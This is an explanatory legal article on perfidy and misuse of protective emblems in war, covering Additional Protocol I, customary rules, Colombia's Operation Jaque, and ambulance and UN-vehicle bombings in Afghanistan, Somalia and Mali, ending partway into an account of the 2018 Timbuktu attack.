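# Perfidy in war: misuse of protective emblems, uniforms and civilian disguise

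## What is perfidy, and what deception does the law allow?

Perfidy in war means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone, then exploiting that belief to harm or capture him. For example, a fighter might wave a white flag and then open fire, or pose as a civilian until he is close enough to shoot. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. It allows most other deception, including camouflage, decoys, mock attacks and false radio traffic, which are known as ruses of war.

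The law treats perfidy differently from other deception because, in practice, protection on a battlefield depends on soldiers believing what they see. A soldier who sees a red cross on a vehicle several hundred metres away cannot inspect it. He holds his fire because he believes the sign, and if it is false, his restraint may put him in danger. As Onishi (2023) explains in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, medical staff are protected with or without the emblem (the red cross, red crescent or red crystal), which only makes their status visible. At the conference of 1974 to 1977 where states negotiated the present rule, Ireland spoke for the sponsors of an amendment who regarded perfidy as a particularly grave military crime. They argued that the Geneva Conventions depend on the will of combatants to apply them, and that this will depends on each side's trust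 in the other's honesty. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, had already stated that deceiving the enemy with a protective flag "may be good cause for refusing to respect such flags".

### The rule in Article 37

The modern rule is in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international armed conflict, meaning war between states: "It is prohibited to kill, injure or capture an adversary by resort to perfidy." The article defines perfidy as acts that lead an adversary to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". It gives four examples: feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce; feigning wounds or sickness; feigning civilian status; and feigning protected status with the signs or uniforms of the United Nations, or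 of a state outside the conflict. The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an online entry for lawyers who deal with cyber operations, divides the rule into four conditions, and an act must meet all four to violate it.

Perfidy requires the deceiver to invite the enemy to form a false belief, and hiding is usually not enough. Onishi borrows a distinction from two American military lawyers: passive deception conceals something that exists, while active deception supplies false evidence of something that does not. A sniper under a camouflage net is using passive deception, because the enemy never notices him and so forms no belief about his status. A sniper who walks down an open road dressed as a farmer is using active deception, because the enemy sees him and mistakes him for a civilian. The distinction is less clear in a crowded town, where a disguise may serve mainly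 to avoid notice. It is clearer at sea, where a missile launcher built to look like a shipping container cannot go unseen on open water, so the disguise can only work by making the enemy take it for cargo. The false belief can also concern the victim's own safety, as when soldiers lay down their arms because their opponents have accepted their surrender, and those opponents then kill them.

Deception is perfidy only if it betrays the enemy's trust in a legal protection. The Swiss jurist Robert Kolb, whom Onishi quotes, says that perfidy deceives the enemy about the law, while a ruse deceives him about a fact. This distinction can be hard to apply. Suppose a bomb in the spare tyre of a parked car kills an officer walking past. He may have ignored the car because the law protects civilian property, but far more probably he ignored it because it looked like an ordinary parked car. Onishi sides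 with the scholars who call that an error of fact, and therefore not perfidy. If the car instead drives towards a checkpoint, the guards have to decide whether they may shoot, and they may well consider the law in doing so.

Kevin Jon Heller, another scholar in that debate, found no support in treaty or custom for treating the disguise of a military object as a civilian one as inherently perfidious. Yet Article 37 lists a *person* feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. Onishi's best explanation is that the law expects combatants to make themselves recognisable, so a person's appearance is evidence of his status, whereas the status of a building or a truck depends on its use. He concedes that a victim may ignore a man in civilian clothes only because the man looks harmless. He considers the rule for persons a legal fiction that spares courts from working out what the victim was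 thinking.

**Intent to betray.** The negotiators' records show that they wanted to leave a soldier free to feign death or injury to save his own life. A soldier who does this abuses a legal protection but means nobody any harm. Onishi calls this "benign" perfidy and doubts whether it is perfidy at all. In other cases intent is hard to prove, since deceivers seldom record their purpose. Onishi suggests asking whether the method would foreseeably lead a reasonable commander to base decisions on legal protection.

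Article 37 applies only if the perfidy results in **death, injury or capture**. The International Cyber Law Toolkit concludes that an operation that only damages property falls outside the rule, however treacherous the method. It is harder to decide whether perfidy caused a death. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, discussed a force that uses perfidy only to delay an attack. It spoke of a "permanent controversy" over whether the perfidy caused any deaths in the fighting that follows. One proposed test asks whether the deaths would have happened but for the deception. Onishi objects that this test catches too much, since it would also count causes as remote as the perpetrator's birth, and would add that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable. He acknowledges that states have not agreed on such a standard.

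### Improper use of signs, and the insignia of other armies

Two articles neighbouring Article 37 forbid acts that people often confuse with perfidy. Even the ICRC's online casebook lists improper use of the red cross as an example of perfidy, although the list in Article 37 does not include it.

Article 38 prohibits the misuse of protective signs, even when it kills nobody and deceives nobody. It sets three slightly different standards. It forbids any improper use of the red cross and its sister emblems. It forbids *deliberate* misuse of other recognised signs, such as the flag of truce and the emblem that marks cultural property. Onishi traces this weaker wording to states that had not joined the convention on cultural property and refused to take on the full duty indirectly. Finally, it forbids any use of the United Nations emblem that the organisation has not authorised.

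The law allows protective and indicative uses of the red cross or red crescent emblem, with different rules for each. Protective use tells an enemy not to attack. It is reserved for medical and religious personnel, medical units and medical transports, under the authority of a party to the conflict, and the sign should be large enough to see from far away. Indicative use only shows that a person or object belongs to the Red Cross or Red Crescent movement. It gives no protection beyond what every civilian has, so the sign must be small and must not appear on armlets or rooftops. National societies may use the protective form when they work as auxiliaries to the army's medical service, with their government's authorisation and under military law. The ICRC and the international federation of national societies may use it in wartime when their work requires it. A national society that paints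 a huge red cross on the roof of an ordinary office without authority therefore uses the emblem improperly, even if it means no harm.

Article 39 bans all use of the flags, insignia and uniforms of neutral states and other states outside the conflict. It bans the use of enemy uniforms only during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. It does not change the older rules on espionage and the use of flags at sea. Wearing an enemy uniform is distinct from perfidy because it makes the wearer look like a comrade, and the law of war does not protect someone from attack merely for being a comrade.

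Five invented cases show where the lines fall.

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An army sets up an inflatable tank and the enemy wastes bombs on it. | Ruse of war | Article 37 names decoys as lawful. The enemy is wrong about a fact. |
| A headquarters sends radio orders to a division that does not exist. The enemy moves his reserves and loses hundreds of men. | Ruse of war | Men die because of the lie, but the lie had nothing to do with legal protection. |
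| Soldiers paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Nobody attacks it, and it reaches the depot. | Improper use | Article 38 requires neither a victim nor a deceived enemy. |
| Guards wave the same truck through a checkpoint, and soldiers hidden inside shoot them. | Improper use and perfidy | The guards relied on the emblem, and the soldiers used that reliance to kill. |
| A gunman lies down as if wounded and kills the enemy soldier who comes to help. | Perfidy | He shows no emblem. Pretending to be hors de combat (out of the fight, and so protected) is enough. |

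The last is close to the example in *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*, a short public guide from the Ukrainian Red Cross. A sixth case fits none of the classes. Saboteurs in civilian clothes walk past a sentry, blow up an unmanned radar and leave without hurting anyone. They invite confidence in a legal protection, so their act is not a permitted ruse under Article 37. But Article 37 does not prohibit the act either, because they kill, injure or capture nobody. Article 38 does not apply because they use no protected sign. They might lose prisoner-of-war status under a separate rule.

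### From the Lieber Code to the customary rules

The distinction between perfidy and lawful deception is much older than the treaties. The Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek wrote in 1737 that every species of deceit was lawful in war, "perfidy only excepted". He reasoned that once a belligerent has given his word to an enemy, the two stop being enemies as far as that word extends. The Lieber Code adopted the same distinction but defined perfidy broadly. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* collects the relevant articles. One treated using the enemy's flag to deceive him in battle as perfidy. Another allowed the death penalty for treacherous *attempts* to injure an enemy, because such attempts were so dangerous and so hard to guard against.

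The Hague Regulations of 1907, part of a widely adopted treaty, forbade killing or wounding "treacherously" (Article 23(b)) and improper use of the flag of truce, the enemy's flag and uniform, and the badges of the Geneva Convention (Article 23(f)). Article 24 permitted ruses. The Regulations count as customary law, according to *I Spy* (2025), an Articles of War essay on military espionage that relies on the Nuremberg tribunal and the International Court of Justice. The Regulations did not define treachery, but lawyers generally took it to mean a breach of good faith, whether or not it involved a legal protection.

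When work on a new treaty began, the ICRC tried to keep that breadth. Under its 1972 draft, any unlawful act that betrayed an enemy's confidence would have been perfidy. Several states found this too vague, and the 1977 text limits perfidy to betraying an enemy's confidence in legal protection. But it also widened the old rule by adding capture to killing and injuring.

In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary law, the rules that arise from states' general practice and their belief that the law requires it, and that bind states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* sets out nine rules on deception. Rule 57 permits ruses that break no other rule. Rules 58 to 63 cover the white flag, the red cross and its related emblems, the United Nations emblem, other recognised emblems, and the insignia of the enemy and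 of neutrals. Rule 65 repeats the ban in Article 37. Rule 64 is slightly broader than Article 37. It forbids agreeing to suspend combat with the intention of attacking an enemy who relies on the agreement, whereas the drafters of Article 37 deliberately left local agreements between belligerents out of their definition. Onishi thinks that abusing some of these agreements, such as a truce to collect the wounded, could still be perfidy because they are so closely tied to humanitarian duties.

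### Is perfidious capture unlawful everywhere?

The ICRC and the United States differ over the word "capturing" in Rule 65. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the question for its forces is what customary law requires. The International Cyber Law Toolkit sets out both positions. The ICRC's commentary holds that custom forbids killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists only killing and wounding, and adds that inviting false confidence in order to capture enemy personnel "may not be prohibited".

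Jackson, a retired colonel who advised the US Army's chief lawyer on the law of war, takes the narrower view for non-international conflicts. He points out that the Hague Regulations did not mention capture, that Additional Protocol I limits grave breaches to acts causing death or serious injury, and that the corresponding crime in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers only killing and wounding. The first point is strong, because if capture entered the rule in 1977, anyone who claims that the ban on perfidious capture binds states outside the treaty needs to show later practice. The other two prove less, because they concern what courts may punish, and a rule can bind an army even if some breaches of it are not crimes. Article 37, for example, forbids perfidious capture, although the Protocol's list of grave breaches leaves it out. Jackson's own history also includes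 a precedent that is awkward for his view. Van Bynkershoek's example of perfidy was a capture in which nobody died: a Dutch sea captain offered the governor of the Canary Islands a passage and then held him for ransom.

The dispute makes no difference when two states that have both ratified the Protocol fight each other, but it matters for American forces and in civil wars.

### Wars that are not between states

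Additional Protocol II, the companion treaty on non-international armed conflict, contains no article on perfidy. It protects civilians, the wounded and medical personnel, and its Article 12 forbids improper use of the emblem. The omission looks more like an accident of negotiation than a decision. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the ICRC's customary law study, recounts that a committee had put a provision on ruses into the draft, and that the conference removed it at the last moment as part of a package to get a simpler text adopted.

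Jackson fills the gap by inferring the ban on perfidy from the duty to spare civilians and medics, which he argues cannot survive if fighters may freely pose as them. He acknowledges that the direct evidence is poor, with little or no sign of prosecutions under international law for perfidy in internal wars and no clear statements by states that the law binds them on the point. He relies on *Tadić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first case, in which the judges named perfidy among the prohibitions that had extended to internal wars. They cited a decision of Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations. He adds that in 2011 American forces in Afghanistan told their members not to conceal weapons "with a perfidious intent".

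One national judgment and a staff memorandum would be weak evidence of a worldwide custom. The Rome Statute is stronger evidence because states negotiated it and chose to make treacherous killing or wounding a war crime in internal conflicts too. The rule on killing and wounding therefore seems secure. The rule on capture is less certain, as are the customary rules on enemy and neutral insignia, which Henckaerts marks as only "arguably" applicable to internal wars. Governments also have more freedom in practice than the text of the rule suggests. Their police and intelligence officers routinely work in plain clothes, which Jackson does not consider perfidy as long as they do not use the disguise to attack.

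### Did states narrow the rule too far?

Sean Watts, an American law professor and army reserve lawyer, argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that the law on perfidy has developed in the wrong direction since 1907. He says the prohibition exists so that enemies can keep dealing with each other, to exchange wounded or accept a surrender, and that even a single betrayal can end this for good. Over the twentieth century, he argues, states turned a principle of honourable conduct that any soldier could grasp into a list of technical elements better suited to tribunals. He sorts perfidy into three classes. "Simple" perfidy abuses a legal protection without causing death, injury or capture, and Article 37 does not forbid it. "Prohibited" perfidy causes one of those results. "Grave" perfidy requires both death or serious injury and the abuse of a recognised protective sign, and it is the only class that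 states party to the Protocol must prosecute or extradite for as a grave breach. A gunman who feigns a wound and kills his rescuer falls outside this class because he used no sign.

Onishi explains the reason for the worry. An army that keeps losing equipment to men dressed as civilians will start to treat civilians differently, even if nobody dies in the raids.

There is a respectable case for the present formula, and Watts accepts that it perhaps makes enforcement in court easier. A judge cannot fairly convict a soldier for falling short of a standard of honour that nobody has defined, and states told the ICRC roughly this in the 1970s. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a United States Army teaching text, notes that the ICRC could not find support for an absolute ban. Such a ban would also have covered someone who plays dead to survive. Articles 38 and 39 already forbid much of what Article 37 leaves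 out, even when there is no casualty. The remaining gap is smaller than the phrase "simple perfidy" suggests, and consists mostly of people who pose as civilians or as wounded, without any protected sign, to destroy property or gain time.

The history is also less one-sided than Watts suggests. He reads the Hague Regulations as requiring no particular result, but Article 23(b) expressly mentions killing and wounding, and the 1977 text added capture. He is right that the law came to protect a narrower kind of trust, moving from good faith in general to belief in a legal protection.

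Two proposals try to repair the rule without returning to a general appeal to honour. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, would make the attempt unlawful. A gunman who feigns a wound, fires and misses has done everything that a successful one did, and it is odd that missing should exempt him from the prohibition. This change would stop the rule from depending on luck, but it would not cover the saboteurs at the radar, who never tried to kill or capture anybody. Onishi's proposal might cover them. He observes that Article 37 does not classify such conduct as a ruse, so its legality is at least open, and he would let judges apply the general principle of good faith. The difficulty, which he reports himself, is that the International Court of Justice has held at least twice that good faith is not "in itself a source of obligation".

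## Did Colombia commit perfidy in Operation Jaque?

On 2 July 2008, in Operation Jaque, Colombian soldiers disguised as aid workers flew into a jungle clearing, freed 15 hostages and captured two of the guerrillas holding them. The law on perfidy is least settled in cases like this, where soldiers fighting a war inside their own country capture enemies but kill nobody. One of the soldiers wore a red cross, which was plainly unlawful. Whether the rest of the disguise was perfidy depends on whether customary law forbids perfidious capture in internal wars.

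### How the army deceived the guerrillas

The hostages were prisoners of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group that had fought the government for over four decades. They included three American military contractors, 11 Colombian soldiers and police officers, and Ingrid Betancourt, a politician whom FARC had kidnapped during her 2002 presidential campaign. *Operación JAQUE* (Briscoe and Kulich, 2018), a US Army history based largely on interviews with participants, traces the plan to sergeants in an army signals unit that had broken FARC's radio codes.

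The sergeants proposed to impersonate both ends of the radio link between Gerardo Aguilar, known as César, and his superior, known as Mono Jojoy. César's unit held the hostages, and he had not met Mono Jojoy for more than three years. The army jammed Mono Jojoy's radio operator and asked César a harmless question, "How is the cargo?" César's operator answered "Fine". Two civilian secretaries who sounded like the FARC operators then sent messages from a primitive camp outside Bogotá, where the background noise matched that of a jungle radio station. The messages persuaded César to gather the hostages for a flight to meet FARC's new leader, Alfonso Cano.

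The army invented a humanitarian organisation to explain the helicopter, modelling it on the Venezuelan missions that had collected released hostages earlier that year. The organisation had a website and an office with a dozen secretaries. COHA's *Does The End Justify The Means?*, a commentary from a research group on Latin America, adds that it had the same registry number as a real Spanish charity, Humanitarian Global, and nearly copied the charity's website text. The air force repainted two helicopters mostly white. *COLOMBIA* (Vieira, 2008), a news report on the leaked video of the operation, says they carried an invented logo, the words "International Humanitarian Mission" and the crossed-out rifle that aid missions display to show that they are unarmed. The team included real medical staff, as well as people posing as foreign aid workers, as FARC representatives in Che Guevara T-shirts,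 and as a television crew from the Venezuela-based network Telesur.

One helicopter landed and stayed for a little over 20 minutes. The team leader flattered César while the "cameraman" filmed him. The helicopter then took off with the 15 hostages, César and a second guerrilla, Alexander Farfán. In the air the soldiers threw both men to the floor, stripped them to their underwear and tied them up. Briscoe and Kulich write that nobody was injured, but Vieira reports that a blow to Farfán drew a drop of blood, which landed on Betancourt.

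A documentary film-maker, Gonzalo Guillén, later alleged that the government had negotiated the release with the two guerrillas and paid hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Colombia Reports, an English-language news site, recorded former president Álvaro Uribe's angry denial and the prosecutor general's announcement that she would investigate him. If the two guerrillas knew about the plan, nobody deceived them and there was no perfidy against them. The participants' accounts describe a real deception, and the legal debate has proceeded on that basis.

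### How the official account changed

Immediately after the rescue, Uribe, Defence Minister Juan Manuel Santos and the two most senior generals all said the team had used no genuine humanitarian emblem, according to a CNN report republished by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor. A military source then showed CNN photographs of the team. The ICRC teaching case *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* reprints CNN's description of the photographs. In one, about 15 people pose beside a helicopter, and one man wears a bib with a red cross and the French words "Comité International Genève".

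On 16 July Uribe admitted that an officer had worn the emblem. He said the man saw a crowd of guerrillas as the helicopter was about to land, feared for his life and pulled the bib over his jacket. Swissinfo's *Apology after Red Cross symbol worn by rescuer* quotes Uribe as saying that the officer acted "mistakenly and contrary to orders". But CNN's source had already said that the photographs were taken moments before the mission took off, which gave reason to doubt Uribe's account on the day he gave it.

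The Colombian broadcaster RCN refuted it on 4 August with a leaked video that shows an officer wearing the bib at a farm before the helicopters leave for the pickup. Towards the end, members of the team burn the mission's emblems, and one jokes that they are "burning the evidence". Two days later Uribe blamed the military for misleading the internal inquiry. He told reporters that errors made in good faith could be excused, but a lie in an investigation of this importance could not, according to MercoPress' *Red Cross emblem* (2008).

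The video does not show who approved the bib, but Briscoe and Kulich's account makes it harder to believe that one officer acted alone. They write that a panel including the army's commander, General Mario Montoya, examined every team member's manner and clothing for flaws before the mission. The panel may never have seen the bib, but the officer wore it openly among his colleagues and in front of a camera.

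The ICRC had at first accepted Uribe's explanation and called his admission "very important". On 6 August the ICRC (2008) said that the misuse now appeared deliberate and that, if the images were authentic, it deplored the misuse. Human Rights Watch called for an independent investigation into who in the chain of command "knew or should have known". Both objected only to the misuse of the emblem, not to soldiers posing as aid workers or capturing two men by doing so.

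### The bib and the false mission under the law

Colombia is a party to Additional Protocol II, whose Article 12 forbids improper use of the emblem. A soldier on an undercover operation has no right to wear the red cross, so wearing the bib clearly broke that rule. Uribe's July explanation would not have changed this, because Article 12 makes no exception for an officer who acts out of fear, and it mattered only for deciding who was responsible.

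Vice-President Francisco Santos argued that the misuse was not a war crime because "no one was killed or injured". That is a reasonable answer to the charge of a war crime, but not to the charge of improper use. Mark Ellis, head of the International Bar Association, told CNN that the use of the emblem could be a war crime. However, the articles CNN cited come from Additional Protocol I, which treats misuse of the emblem as a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. *Permissible Ruse or Perfidy*, published on the legal blog Opinio Juris the day after the rescue, explains why that treaty did not appear to cover Colombia's war with FARC.

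Article 12 does not cover the false humanitarian mission, because an invented logo is not a protective emblem. If any rule forbade the mission, it was the customary ban on perfidy. *Permissible Perfidy?*, an article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* by Dehn, a US Army lawyer who taught at West Point, gives the most detailed analysis. Dehn separates the rescue from the capture. Freeing hostages does not kill, injure or capture an adversary, so if the team had left both guerrillas behind, there would have been no perfidious act to prosecute. He calls the false mission by itself a permissible ruse, though "not prohibited" would be more exact, since the mission invited trust in a legal protection.

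Dehn concludes that the capture, by contrast, meets every element of perfidy as Article 37 defines it. The soldiers posed as aid workers and journalists, who are civilians, and so invited the guerrillas to believe that the law protected their visitors from attack. They meant to exploit that belief, and they used it to take two prisoners. They had also planned the capture in advance. César had already learned from the false radio messages that he would travel with the hostages, and he says that the team repeated this just before take-off.

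A lawyer defending the soldiers could argue that César boarded because he thought his own leaders had ordered him to, and that the false orders and the men posing as comrades in Che Guevara T-shirts were ordinary ruses. The orders explain why he agreed to make the journey, but they explain less well why he let a strange helicopter land among his men and boarded it with only one companion. César's lawyer said that the red cross and the apparent presence of reporters had helped to convince him. César was facing trial and had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the trouble that the army took over the disguise. If it is true, the bib also contributed to the capture, and was part of any perfidy as well as a breach of Article 12.

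It is uncertain whether customary law bans perfidious capture in a civil war. The ICRC concluded in its study of customary law that it does, but Dehn examined the evidence and calls that conclusion "quite tenuous". He sorted 25 military manuals by the wording of their rule and found that nine essentially follow Article 37, while 16 use older wording that mentions only killing and wounding. The ICRC also cites 25 national laws, but only nine of them expressly cover civil wars, and six of those nine incorporate the crimes in the Rome Statute, which do not include perfidious capture. Some evidence does support the ICRC, including a 2006 American statute that made perfidious capture punishable by military commission in any kind of armed conflict. That statute is hard to reconcile with the doubts about such a ban in the Pentagon's own manual.

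Customary law forbids injuring by perfidy more clearly than capturing by it, but the blow to Farfán drew only a drop of blood, which is a weak basis for a war crime. The most defensible conclusion is that the capture would have been perfidy in a war between states bound by Additional Protocol I, and that in Colombia's war it was unlawful only if the ICRC is right about customary law.

### Did the world's approval weaken the rule?

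Governments and humanitarian organisations almost universally welcomed the rescue, as did the United Nations Secretary-General. On the day of the rescue, Human Rights Watch commended the security forces for a mission that "respected international humanitarian law". The ICRC had argued that customary law forbids perfidy in civil wars, relying partly on the absence of contrary official practice and on the condemnation of violations. Dehn reasons that if condemnation helps to show that a rule exists, its absence after an official operation may suggest that the rule does not exist.

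Dehn considers several explanations for the silence. Onlookers may have thought that only the misuse of a *recognised* emblem counts, but he rejects this because the Rome Statute's definition of treacherous killing or wounding covers the betrayal of any protected status. They may also have excused the capture because the operation's main purpose was to free hostages. He finds no such exception in the treaties, and warns that one would lead armies to invent benign purposes for operations whose real aim was to kill or capture. He is left with two possibilities. One is that perfidious capture is lawful in civil wars, or at most a minor, non-criminal violation. The other is that people saw this capture as "illegal but legitimate".

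The approval is weak evidence for any of this. A government can welcome the rescue of hostages without having formed a view on the law of perfidy. Much of the praise came within hours, when few facts were known and Colombia was denying any misuse of emblems. Human Rights Watch based its commendation on reports that no civilians had been hurt. Colombian officials denied using an emblem, then apologised for using one. In their reported statements, they did not claim a right to capture guerrillas by posing as aid workers. Dehn himself doubts that the reaction rested on legal analysis, and he admits that FARC, with its long record of violations, was "the most unsympathetic of 'victims'".

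The ICRC's silence deserves more weight, because the ICRC drafted the customary rule and knew by August that the team had posed as a humanitarian mission. But it was concerned first with its own emblem and needed to keep working with the government, and silence for those reasons does not amount to a legal opinion.

### Should a bloodless rescue be excused?

One argument for excusing Colombia is that FARC was committing a war crime by holding hostages, some for many years, and the army ended it without firing a shot. In a comment on the Opinio Juris post, the law professor Kenneth Anderson asked whether guerrillas committing such a crime deserve the full benefit of a rule meant for fighters who obey the law. Dehn replied that wrongdoing by the people deceived does not matter. The ban exists to protect real aid workers, who face the same danger whether the person deceived is a hostage-taker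 or an ordinary soldier.

Dehn is also wary of judging the operation by its outcome, because the soldiers could only partly control whether the capture stayed bloodless. According to reports he cites, they struck César and injected him with a sedative, and either act could have caused serious harm. Vieira reports that if the guerrillas had seen through the trick, a button in the helicopter would have called in an all-out air force attack. Dehn would treat perfidious capture as a crime but punish it less severely than perfidious killing.

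The usual legal defences do not fit well. Self-defence requires an actual or imminent attack, and the hostages, though badly treated, were not facing one at that moment. Dehn's main objection is that such defences excuse the use of force, which soldiers in war may already use to capture enemy fighters. Perfidy is wrong because it is done in bad faith, and a justification for force does not excuse bad faith. Dehn thinks the soldiers who carried out the plan could probably rely on superior orders, since the law was too unclear to make the capture manifestly illegal. That defence would not help those who gave the orders.

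The closest legal justification is reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the other side stop breaking the law. Here, a minor violation would have ended a much graver one. But a reprisal requires a prior warning, which would have ruined the operation, and the ICRC denies that parties to a civil war have any right to reprisals. The moral case is still strong for the rescue but weaker for the capture, which Dehn regards as a secondary aim and which exposed future aid missions to the same suspicion.

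### Punishment and the effect on aid work

An internal government inquiry in July produced the officer's story about his nerves. Uribe said the officer would face no sanction and took responsibility himself. Expatica, a news site for expatriates, quotes him as saying that the officer would be asked to seek his colleagues' forgiveness. After the video appeared, the Defence Ministry announced a new inquiry among the team. Neither the press coverage nor Briscoe and Kulich's history, written ten years later, reports that the new inquiry led to a charge or penalty. Vieira reports that Santos withdrew the plan to give the team Colombia's highest honour, but Briscoe and Kulich say the team received it.

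Many people feared that the deception would lead to deaths later. FARC had released hostages to the Red Cross before, and might now refuse to. The Committee to Protect Journalists warned Santos in *Colombia admits impersonation of journalists in FARC rescue* (2008) that soldiers posing as a Telesur crew could endanger reporters. The evidence from the following months is more reassuring, at least for the ICRC. In August its spokesman in Colombia told Vieira that none of its 12 offices there had had problems since the rescue. The ICRC news release *Colombia* (2009) describes how FARC handed over four captive police officers and soldiers with ICRC delegates present on 1 February 2009, seven months after Jaque. The delegates heard an aircraft overhead during the handover, which caused "considerable tension".

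FARC therefore continued to trust the ICRC enough to release prisoners through it. This is weak evidence of whether FARC still trusted smaller aid groups, which lack the ICRC's long-standing contacts with the guerrillas and more closely resemble the invented mission. Any loss of trust would also be hard to attribute to this operation. Swissinfo's *Red Cross to stay in Colombia* notes that FARC fighters had already fired on ambulances bearing the red cross, claiming they carried soldiers.

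## How have ambulances and UN-marked vehicles been used to carry fighters and bombs?

Armed groups have hidden bombs in ambulances in Afghanistan and in vehicles with United Nations markings in Somalia and Mali to get past guards. These attacks are well established, because the attackers claimed them and witnesses or officials described the vehicles. There is much less evidence that ambulances have carried healthy fighters or weapons. Most of it is accusations by one side in a war against the other. Israel withdrew one of the best-known accusations, that Palestinians had loaded a rocket into a UN ambulance in 2004.

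### What may an ambulance carry?

An ambulance may lawfully carry wounded fighters from either side once they are out of the fight. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, medics may carry arms to defend themselves and their patients, and a medical unit keeps its protection if it holds rifles and ammunition taken from the wounded and not yet handed over. A photograph of a gunman in an ambulance is therefore weak evidence of misuse until someone establishes whether he was wounded.

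A medical transport may be used only for medical work, so carrying healthy fighters or a supply of weapons under the emblem is improper use. The vehicle can also lose its protection from attack, although the enemy must normally first give a warning and time to comply.

Driving a bomb to a target under the emblem is also improper use, and it becomes perfidy when the bomb kills or injures the enemy soldiers or police whom the emblem deceived. Attackers who target civilians commit a separate and usually graver crime, whether or not they use a disguise.

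### Ambulance bombs in Afghanistan

The clearest case is the attack on a police training centre outside Kandahar on 7 April 2011, because the Taliban admitted that it broke the law. *Emblem misuse on ambulances in Afghanistan*, an ICRC training page, reports that the attackers used an ambulance in a suicide attack that killed twelve people. It describes the armed opposition sending ambulances displaying the emblem and packed with explosives "through security cordons", but does not describe what the guards asked or checked.

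The ICRC condemned the attack the same day. In its news release *Afghanistan* (2011), Jacques de Maio, its head of operations for South Asia, said that using an ambulance to deceive an adversary in an attack is perfidy. That classification is sound. An ambulance can get close to a police compound because the law requires the police to spare it, and provincial officials said that almost all the casualties belonged to the security forces.

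Five days later, *Taliban rue ambulance attack* (2011), a report by the humanitarian news service IRIN, quoted Taliban spokesman Zabihullah Mujahid acknowledging the violation. He promised an investigation and said, "This will not happen again." The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, calls the apology extremely rare.

The Taliban could not plausibly have claimed ignorance of the rule, because they had invoked the protection of medical sites against the government six days before they exploited it in the attack. On 1 April they complained that a district governor in the eastern province of Laghman had moved into a clinic with armed men, and threatened to attack it unless the UN and the ICRC got him out. Provincial officials told IRIN on 10 April that the governor had been ordered to leave and that no armed people remained. Mujahid alleged that he was still using the clinic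 at night.

Less than seven years later, Mujahid claimed a much deadlier ambulance bombing for the Taliban. On 27 January 2018 a suicide bomber in Kabul killed at least 95 people, most of them civilians, and injured 158, according to PBS's *Car bomb kills at least 95 in Afghanistan* (2018). That was the toll on the day of the attack, and officials warned that it might rise because some of the wounded were in critical condition.

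The bomber passed the first checkpoint by saying he was taking a patient to the nearby Jamhuriat hospital. Police stopped him at the second, and he detonated the explosives. *At Least 95 Killed As Ambulance Bomb Rocks Kabul* quotes an official who said the police there had "recognized" him, without explaining how. DW's *Bomb blast leaves dozens dead in Kabul* gives the same version. All three reports rely on the Interior Ministry's deputy spokesman, Nasrat Rahimi, so their agreement does not independently confirm what happened at the checkpoints. The Taliban's claim of responsibility does confirm who was behind the attack.

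### Stolen UN vehicles in Mogadishu and Gao

On 17 September 2009, suicide bombers from al-Shabaab, a Somali group inspired by al-Qaeda, drove two white vehicles with UN markings into the headquarters of the African Union's peacekeeping force in Mogadishu. "We thought they were real UN cars carrying white people," a witness told Reuters. The cars probably were real UN vehicles. The Long War Journal's *Shabaab suicide attack kills 9, including senior African Union commander* (2009) reports that they had been looted from a compound in the town of Baidoa, but the Los Angeles Times' *Somalia militants hit African Union base; 9 dead* reports that its sources could not say whether they were stolen or merely disguised.

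The base was one of the most heavily guarded places in the city, and the bombers did not rely on the markings alone to get in. According to *Attack on general barracks of the peace keeping forces causes alarm*, a report by the Catholic news agency Agenzia Fides, they joined a convoy of Burundian soldiers and travelled with it for nearly three kilometres before detonating their explosives in front of the commander's building. The Long War Journal instead describes two truckloads of Somali troops following the UN vehicles. In both accounts, the guards saw the vehicles arrive with soldiers.

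The first reports put the death toll at nine, including the force's deputy commander. A day later, the Mail & Guardian's *Mogadishu bombings pile pressure on peacekeepers* (2009) reported at least 17 peacekeepers killed, making it the deadliest attack on the force since it deployed in 2007. Agenzia Fides lists the dead as 12 Burundian soldiers, five Ugandans and four Somali citizens. It also reports a claim that al-Shabaab held six more UN vehicles, but the claim came only from Somali government sources, one side in the war.

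On 29 November 2016 al-Mourabitoun, a group within al-Qaeda's North African branch, carried out a similar attack on the airport at Gao in Mali, which UN forces were using. The attack killed nobody. A UN security source told Reuters that the attackers had passed the regular checkpoints in vehicles with a UN label. The Long War Journal's *AQIM claims two attacks in northern Mali* (2016) reports that a car bomb went off at a further checkpoint near the UN buildings and badly damaged them.

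Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2017) says that the group used two UN-labelled vehicles loaded with explosives and thereby committed "the war crime of perfidy". The known facts do not establish that crime, because the blast killed nobody and a charge of treacherous killing or wounding therefore depends on whether it wounded someone. The attackers' use of the UN's name was unlawful in either case.

### The attack on the Timbuktu base

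On 14 April 2018, attackers used peacekeepers' dress and a vehicle with UN markings in an assault on the "Super Camp" beside Timbuktu's airport. The camp housed troops of MINUSMA, the UN peacekeeping mission in Mali, alongside French soldiers fighting jihadist groups in Operation Barkhane. The attackers began firing rockets or mortar shells at the camp at about 2 p.m., then tried to break in with vehicles carrying bombs. The fighting lasted about four hours.

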